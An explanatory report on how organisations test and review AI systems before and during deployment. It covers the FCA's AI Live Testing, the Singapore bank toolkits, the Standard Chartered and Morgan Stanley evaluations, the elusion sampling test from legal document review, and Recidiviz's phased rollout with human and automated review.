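Utah has published physicians' verdicts on its AI prescription renewals without giving the number of cases. Accounts from banks and from corrections work tend to describe who reviewed the outputs and how, but not how many errors the reviewers found. Lawyers who sort documents for court cases have a simple sampling test for what their software missed, and other fields could copy it.

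### The FCA's AI Live Testing

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, runs a scheme called AI Live Testing for firms that are about to use AI with real customers. According to the FCA's *FS25/5* (2025), the regulator proposed the scheme in April 2025 and received 67 responses, from regulated firms, technology companies, academics and civil society. The FCA (2025) named seven firms in the first group, and in spring 2026 the FCA (2026) named eight in the second:

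| Group | Firms | Uses include |
|---|---|---|
| First, from October 2025 | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Debt resolution, financial advice, complaints handling, help with spending and saving |
| Second, from April 2026 | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, Scottish Widows, UBS | Support for investment choices, credit score insights, payments by AI agents, detection of money laundering, identity checks |

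To take part, a firm needs a working prototype, some test results and a plan to launch within a few months. Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's data science unit, says in *AI Live Testing* that the regulator wants to help firms escape "perpetual pilots", in which a system never gets beyond the trial stage.

The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, from January 2026, divides the work into three stages:

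1. **Discovery.** The firm explains what the system is for, how it works, who oversees it and how the firm has tested it. The firm and the FCA then agree on the main risks.
2. **Framework validation.** The FCA and its technical partner, a London company called Advai, assess the firm's plans for testing and monitoring. They look mainly at how well the plans address the risks from the first stage.
3. **Testing and evaluation.** The firm runs the system with real customers and monitors it against the agreed risks and measures. The firm and the FCA evaluate the findings together.

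The FCA examines the whole system, including the human review around it. Towers explains that the risks of AI can be understood only in the context of a particular use, and Payzun and colleagues make a similar argument against relying on benchmarks. If a bank's model drafts replies to complaints, for example, the FCA would want to discuss both the quality of the drafts and who checks them.

The terms of reference for the FCA's AI Live Testing exclude auditing and technical certification, and they set no minimum number of outputs to check and no maximum error rate. The firm does the testing itself. The FCA can ask for monitoring data, give the firm individual guidance, waive or modify a rule where appropriate, and end the firm's participation at any time. A bank that has completed the scheme has received valuable expert criticism of its plans, but its participation doesn't mean that the FCA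 has approved the product.

The timetable may also limit what some firms can learn. The terms allow about six months for each group, and the length of each test depends on when there is enough monitoring data to judge the system. But every firm must finish in time for the FCA's evaluation report. In six months, a firm that handles 50 complaints a week would have about 1,300 outputs, enough to test whether its serious error rate is below 0.5%. A firm that handles ten a week would have 260, and even if none had a serious error, its serious error rate could be as high as 1.1%.

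#### What the FCA has published

In January 2026 the FCA expected to publish the evaluation report towards the end of the year, but it now plans to do so in the first quarter of 2027. The FCA will seek approval before sharing firms' confidential information, so the report may contain general lessons instead of each firm's error rates. The results may not be typical, because the FCA selected firms that were ready to launch and willing to share their findings.

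The FCA's separate report, *AI in financial services* (2026), published on October 19, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from the regulator's supervision of firms, its contacts with industry and programmes such as AI Live Testing. According to a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the report covers three areas: the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep services running when something fails.

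These examples matter because the FCA has long said it will not write rules specifically for AI, so firms have to work out how the existing rules apply. Latham & Watkins reports that firms have found this hard in new situations. The law firm expects closer supervision and advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. Law360 UK's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers warn the regulator may act over failings it has detected at more than 200 firms. Only 14 firms have joined AI Live Testing, so the FCA must have found most of these failings in other ways.

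In November the FCA (2026) also launched a platform that collects real examples of AI use in financial services, to help firms spot trends and opportunities.

### What banks have published

Singapore has produced some of the most detailed guidance. In March 2026 its central bank, MAS, released a toolkit from Project MindForge, which it developed with 24 banks, insurers and other firms. Yeo (2026), in *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions with case studies*, describes a 26-page handbook for executives, a 173-page operational handbook for the staff who carry out the work, and 23 pages of case studies from the bank DBS, the private bank Julius Baer, the insurer Prudential and an unnamed investment firm. The operational handbook follows the structure of the draft that became Singapore's AI guidelines in October.

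One of DBS's examples is CodeBuddy, a coding assistant for its programmers. DBS introduced it in phases, with human oversight and strict data controls. DBS also assesses the stakes of each use of AI and tracks all its models in a central register. Yeo's article gives no error rate for CodeBuddy and no rule for moving from one phase to the next.

Four days after the toolkit, the Association of Banks in Singapore published a handbook on safeguards for generative AI. It draws on more than 30 uses at member banks, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* (2026). An accompanying spreadsheet shows where in a system's life each safeguard belongs. The handbook's two case studies cover code generation and the extraction and summary of documents. A bank could use the handbook and spreadsheet to choose controls for a pilot, but it would still need results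 from comparable pilots to know how many errors to expect.

#### Standard Chartered's client emails

A case study from the AI Verify Foundation (2025), a Singaporean body that promotes AI testing, describes in unusual detail the testing of a Standard Chartered tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients. The tool combines a client's data and investment preferences with the bank's view of the markets, and a relationship manager reviews the draft. The accounting and consulting firm PwC tested the tool while it was still in an internal pilot.

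Standard Chartered began by giving PwC 20 invented client profiles, with two drafts for each. The two companies then created more profiles, including unusual ones. PwC tested the drafts in three main ways:

- **Accuracy.** An automated judge compared each draft with the information the tool had received, and looked for contradictions and invented facts.
- **Requirements.** PwC turned the tool's own instructions into a checklist, and the judge recorded what share of the requirements each draft met. One check was for "promissory" words, which might lead a client to think that a return was guaranteed.
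- **Consistency.** Software measured how similar the drafts were when the tool wrote several for the same client.

Human experts scored some of the drafts with the same measures to check whether the automated judge was reliable. This was a sensible use of expert time, which the companies found hard to get enough of. But the case study does not give the number of drafts the experts scored or how often they agreed with the judge, so readers can't tell how far to trust the automated scores.

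A draft can meet every requirement on the checklist and still lack something the law requires, such as a risk warning, if the tool's instructions leave it out. A reviewer would need an independent list to catch this, as in the case of the drug manufacturer whose AI agent never mentioned process validation. The consistency test can also miss errors, since a tool that makes the same mistake in every draft will score well.

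Invented clients protect real clients' privacy and let testers create rare situations. However, they are not a random sample of the bank's clients, so the share of bad drafts among them does not estimate the error rate in use. The original 40 drafts would have been too few in any case, because even if they had been independent of one another and all clean, the true error rate could have been as high as 7%.

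The case study is most useful on cost. PwC's team spent about 520 hours and the bank's team about 100, while the language models used for testing cost only a few hundred dollars. At the 15 minutes per output assumed for the insurer, experts could read almost 2,500 drafts in those 620 hours. This comparison slightly overstates the case for manual review, because PwC can rerun its automated tests cheaply when the tool changes. Even so, an automated judge is unlikely to make a bank's first pilot cheap.

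#### Morgan Stanley's adviser assistant

An earlier example is the assistant Morgan Stanley built with GPT-4 to answer financial advisers' questions from the bank's own documents. OpenAI's *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services* describes how the bank tested each use before launch. Advisers and prompt engineers (staff who write instructions for the model) graded its summaries for accuracy and coherence, and the team used the grades to improve the prompts. The team also ran a fixed set of sample questions every day to catch answers that had got worse.

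A second tool, Debrief, turns recordings of client meetings into notes and draft emails. The bank tested it on several types of meeting to see whether it captured the important actions without adding errors. Advisers still review and edit what it writes.

OpenAI sells the underlying model and wrote its account as a customer story, so it is likely to stress success. Its main figure is that more than 98% of adviser teams use the assistant. This shows that advisers find the tool useful, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, since the Los Angeles caseworkers accepted a chatbot's suggestions about as often when the chatbot was bad as when it was good. A Morgan Stanley executive says the assistant went from answering 7,000 questions to being able to "effectively answer any question" from 100,000 documents, but OpenAI does not explain how the bank measured this.

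OpenAI does not mention whether Morgan Stanley tested the improved prompts on new cases.

The two accounts leave out most of what another bank would need:

| | Standard Chartered | Morgan Stanley |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | PwC's automated judge, with human experts on some drafts | Advisers and prompt engineers |
| Sample | 20 invented clients at first; final number not given | Not given |
| Pass rule | Not given | Not given |
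| Result | Confidential | No error rate given |

Both banks may have had strict rules and excellent results, but another bank can copy only their methods and can't use either account to judge what error rate is achievable. The OCBC team that studied invoices and order forms was more open, since it published the share of fields it could release at a stated error rate.

### Sampling what the software set aside

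In a large US lawsuit, each side must usually give the other the relevant documents it holds. A company may have hundreds of thousands of emails and reports to search. Its lawyers can train a classifier, a program that sorts documents into likely relevant and likely irrelevant, and then read only the likely relevant ones. The classifier may mark some relevant documents as likely irrelevant, in which case nobody reads them.

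In legal document review, the elusion test estimates how many relevant documents a classifier missed. Lawyers read a random sample of the documents the classifier set aside as irrelevant. The elusion rate is the share of that sample that turns out to be relevant.

Suppose a classifier sets aside 400,000 documents, and lawyers find 12 relevant ones in a random sample of 2,400. The elusion rate is 12 ÷ 2,400 = 0.5%, so the whole pile contains about 400,000 × 0.5% = 2,000 relevant documents. If the lawyers have already found 18,000 relevant documents elsewhere, then

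recall = found ÷ (found + missed) = 18,000 ÷ (18,000 + 2,000) = 90%.

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. It measures a search the way the catch rate measures a reviewer.

If each document takes a minute to read, reading the sample takes 40 hours, while reading the whole set would take almost 6,700.

#### How the test can mislead

A low elusion rate can accompany a poor search. If the lawyers had found only 1,000 relevant documents, the elusion rate would still be 0.5%, but recall would be 1,000 ÷ 3,000, or 33%. A company could also halve its elusion rate to 0.25% by adding 400,000 obviously irrelevant newsletters to the pile, although the same 2,000 relevant documents would still be missing. The other side should therefore ask for recall as well as the elusion rate.

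The number found must also include only documents that lawyers have confirmed as relevant. If the classifier selected 18,000 documents and only 15,000 of them were relevant, recall would be 15,000 ÷ 17,000, or 88%.

An estimate based on 12 documents is imprecise. The 95% upper confidence bound on the elusion rate is about 0.8%, which would mean about 3,200 missed documents and 85% recall. Even if the sample of 2,400 had contained no relevant documents, about 500 could still have been missed. If the lawyers reading the sample notice only 70% of its relevant documents, the 12 they found imply about 17, and estimated recall falls from 90% to about 86%.

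Recall also gives every document equal weight. One missed email in which rivals agree on a price could decide a case, while hundreds of the other missed documents might be copies of ones the lawyers already had. Lawyers should therefore read the 12 documents as well as count them.

The test also can't detect relevant documents that never reached the classifier. If another 5,000 were in text messages that nobody collected, the true recall would be 18,000 ÷ 25,000, or 72%, but the elusion test estimate would still be 90%.

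#### A search method set by a court

A judge can set the search method for a whole case. US magistrate judge Jeffrey Gilbert (2018) issued an order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a large competition case, on how the parties should search for electronic documents. The order begins with the disclosure of document sources, which testing the documents that the search set aside can't replace. It binds the companies already in the case, any that join later, and related cases that the court may add.

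A pilot inside one firm rarely has this protection. The insurer's head of audit can forbid changes to the rules, but the board could overrule that decision.

#### Using the test elsewhere

The calculation does not depend on how the software sorted the documents, so it works for a language model as well as for an older classifier. But the lawyers have to draw the sample after the final sort. If they read the 12 missed documents, rewrite the model's instructions and sort everything again, they need a new sample.

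Other organisations can use the same test wherever AI screens out items before people review them. A bank might have a model close the money laundering alerts that seem harmless and send the rest to investigators. The bank could check a random sample of the closed alerts, estimate how many suspicious ones the model had closed, and compare that with the number the investigators had confirmed. The insurer did something similar when it sent a second expert some of the drafts on which the first reviewer had agreed with the model.

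### Recidiviz's rollout in corrections

Recidiviz is a US nonprofit that builds software for prison, probation and parole agencies. One of its tools transcribes meetings between officers and the people they supervise and picks out the important information. Inagaki (2026) writes in *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* that many officers supervise 80 to 100 people or more, and many already use general AI tools for their notes. A mistake in a note can affect someone's housing, access to programmes or freedom.

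Recidiviz introduces the tool in four phases:

| Phase | Officers | Human review | Weekly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised | One or two, with Recidiviz staff present | Every output, within two business days | 20 meetings |
| 2. Limited | Up to five, working independently | Every output, with an automated judge running alongside | 50 meetings |
| 3. Capped | Up to ten, with full caseloads | 10% of outputs, including all those flagged | 200 meetings |
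| 4. General release | Up to 20 | A sample, while the judge checks every output | None |

Trained staff at Recidiviz review the tool's output, and the officers who use the tool give feedback. An officer who was at the meeting may remember a remark that the notes leave out, while a trained reviewer can apply the same standard to notes from many officers.

Reviewers grade each output BAD, PARTIAL or GOOD. A BAD output could lead to the wrong official response, for example by recording that someone uses drugs when they said the opposite. A PARTIAL output has significant mistakes that cause inconvenience or reduce trust, such as giving a task to the wrong person. A GOOD output may have minor distortions that a human note-taker might also make. To reach the next phase, the tool must keep both BAD and PARTIAL outputs below limits that get stricter each time. After a sustained rise in errors, it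 goes back a phase.

These are real stage gates, and the weekly limits are an especially good idea because they restrict how many people a bad version can affect. Inagaki writes that moving to the next stage "isn't a judgment call". However, the article doesn't give the limits or the error rates, and it describes BAD outputs only as rare, so readers can't tell whether the limits are demanding.

#### Handing review to an automated judge

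Phase 2 is the main opportunity to test the judge, since people and the judge score the same outputs. The limit of 50 meetings a week makes this slow. Ten weeks would produce 500 outputs, and if 1% of them were BAD, the judge would have only five to find. Even if it found all five, its true catch rate could be as low as 55%. Recidiviz could estimate the rate more precisely by testing the judge on a larger set of notes with planted errors.

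In phase 3 the tool can process four times as many meetings, but people may read fewer outputs. In a full week of 200 meetings, they would read 10%, or 20 outputs, down from 50 in phase 2. Flagged outputs count towards the 10%. If that is a fixed total and the judge flags 15 outputs, people will read only five of the 185 it passed. Those five matter most for finding what the judge misses, so a separate minimum for outputs the judge has passed would be safer.

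After general release, people at Recidiviz still read every output flagged as BAD or PARTIAL and a sample of those graded GOOD. Reading the GOOD sample is effectively an elusion test. If the judge graded 1,900 outputs as GOOD and people found two BAD ones in a random 200, the judge would have missed an estimated 19 BAD outputs. Recidiviz could then estimate the judge's catch rate in live use by dividing the number of BAD outputs it caught by the total number caught and missed.

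Inagaki argues that a better average does not justify a worse outcome for any individual, and Recidiviz also holds itself to this principle. It is an admirable aim where someone's freedom is at stake, but checking a sample cannot confirm that Recidiviz meets it, because some harmful mistakes will fall outside the sample. Someone on parole would be better protected if they could also read the notes about them and correct mistakes before an official relied on the notes.

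### Who reviews, who decides and who sees the results

| Pilot | Who reviews | Who sets the pass mark | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Live Testing | The firm, with a joint evaluation by the FCA | No general pass mark; the FCA assesses the firm's chosen measures | The firm, the FCA and Advai; public report due in early 2027 |
| Standard Chartered | PwC and human experts | Not stated | The bank and PwC |
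| Morgan Stanley | The bank's advisers and prompt engineers | Not stated | The bank, which discussed results with OpenAI |
| Legal document review | Usually lawyers for the side that holds the documents | The parties or the court | Depends on the parties' agreement or the court's order |
| Recidiviz | Its own staff, with feedback from officers | Recidiviz | Recidiviz; it has not published its error rates |

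In most of these pilots, the reviewers work for an organisation that wants the system to succeed, or for a company helping it. Lawyers who run an elusion test are in the same position, since their client would usually prefer to stop searching. But the opposing party wants any documents the search missed and can ask a judge to order a better one. A bank client or someone on parole also has an interest in finding the errors, but is unlikely to know that a pilot took place.

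A regulator can partly fill this gap. Utah's officials see Doctronic's results and decide whether the company can move to the next phase, and the FCA can ask firms for monitoring data. An insurer without such a regulator could show its error counts to a group that represents claimants and let that group choose some of the cases for a second review.

Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold client data and details of how a system works, but a weaker reason to withhold the number of outputs checked, the number of serious errors, the pass mark and the reviewers' employer. Legion Health's pass marks in Utah are public, and an opponent in court is unlikely to accept a recall figure without asking how many documents the lawyers read.
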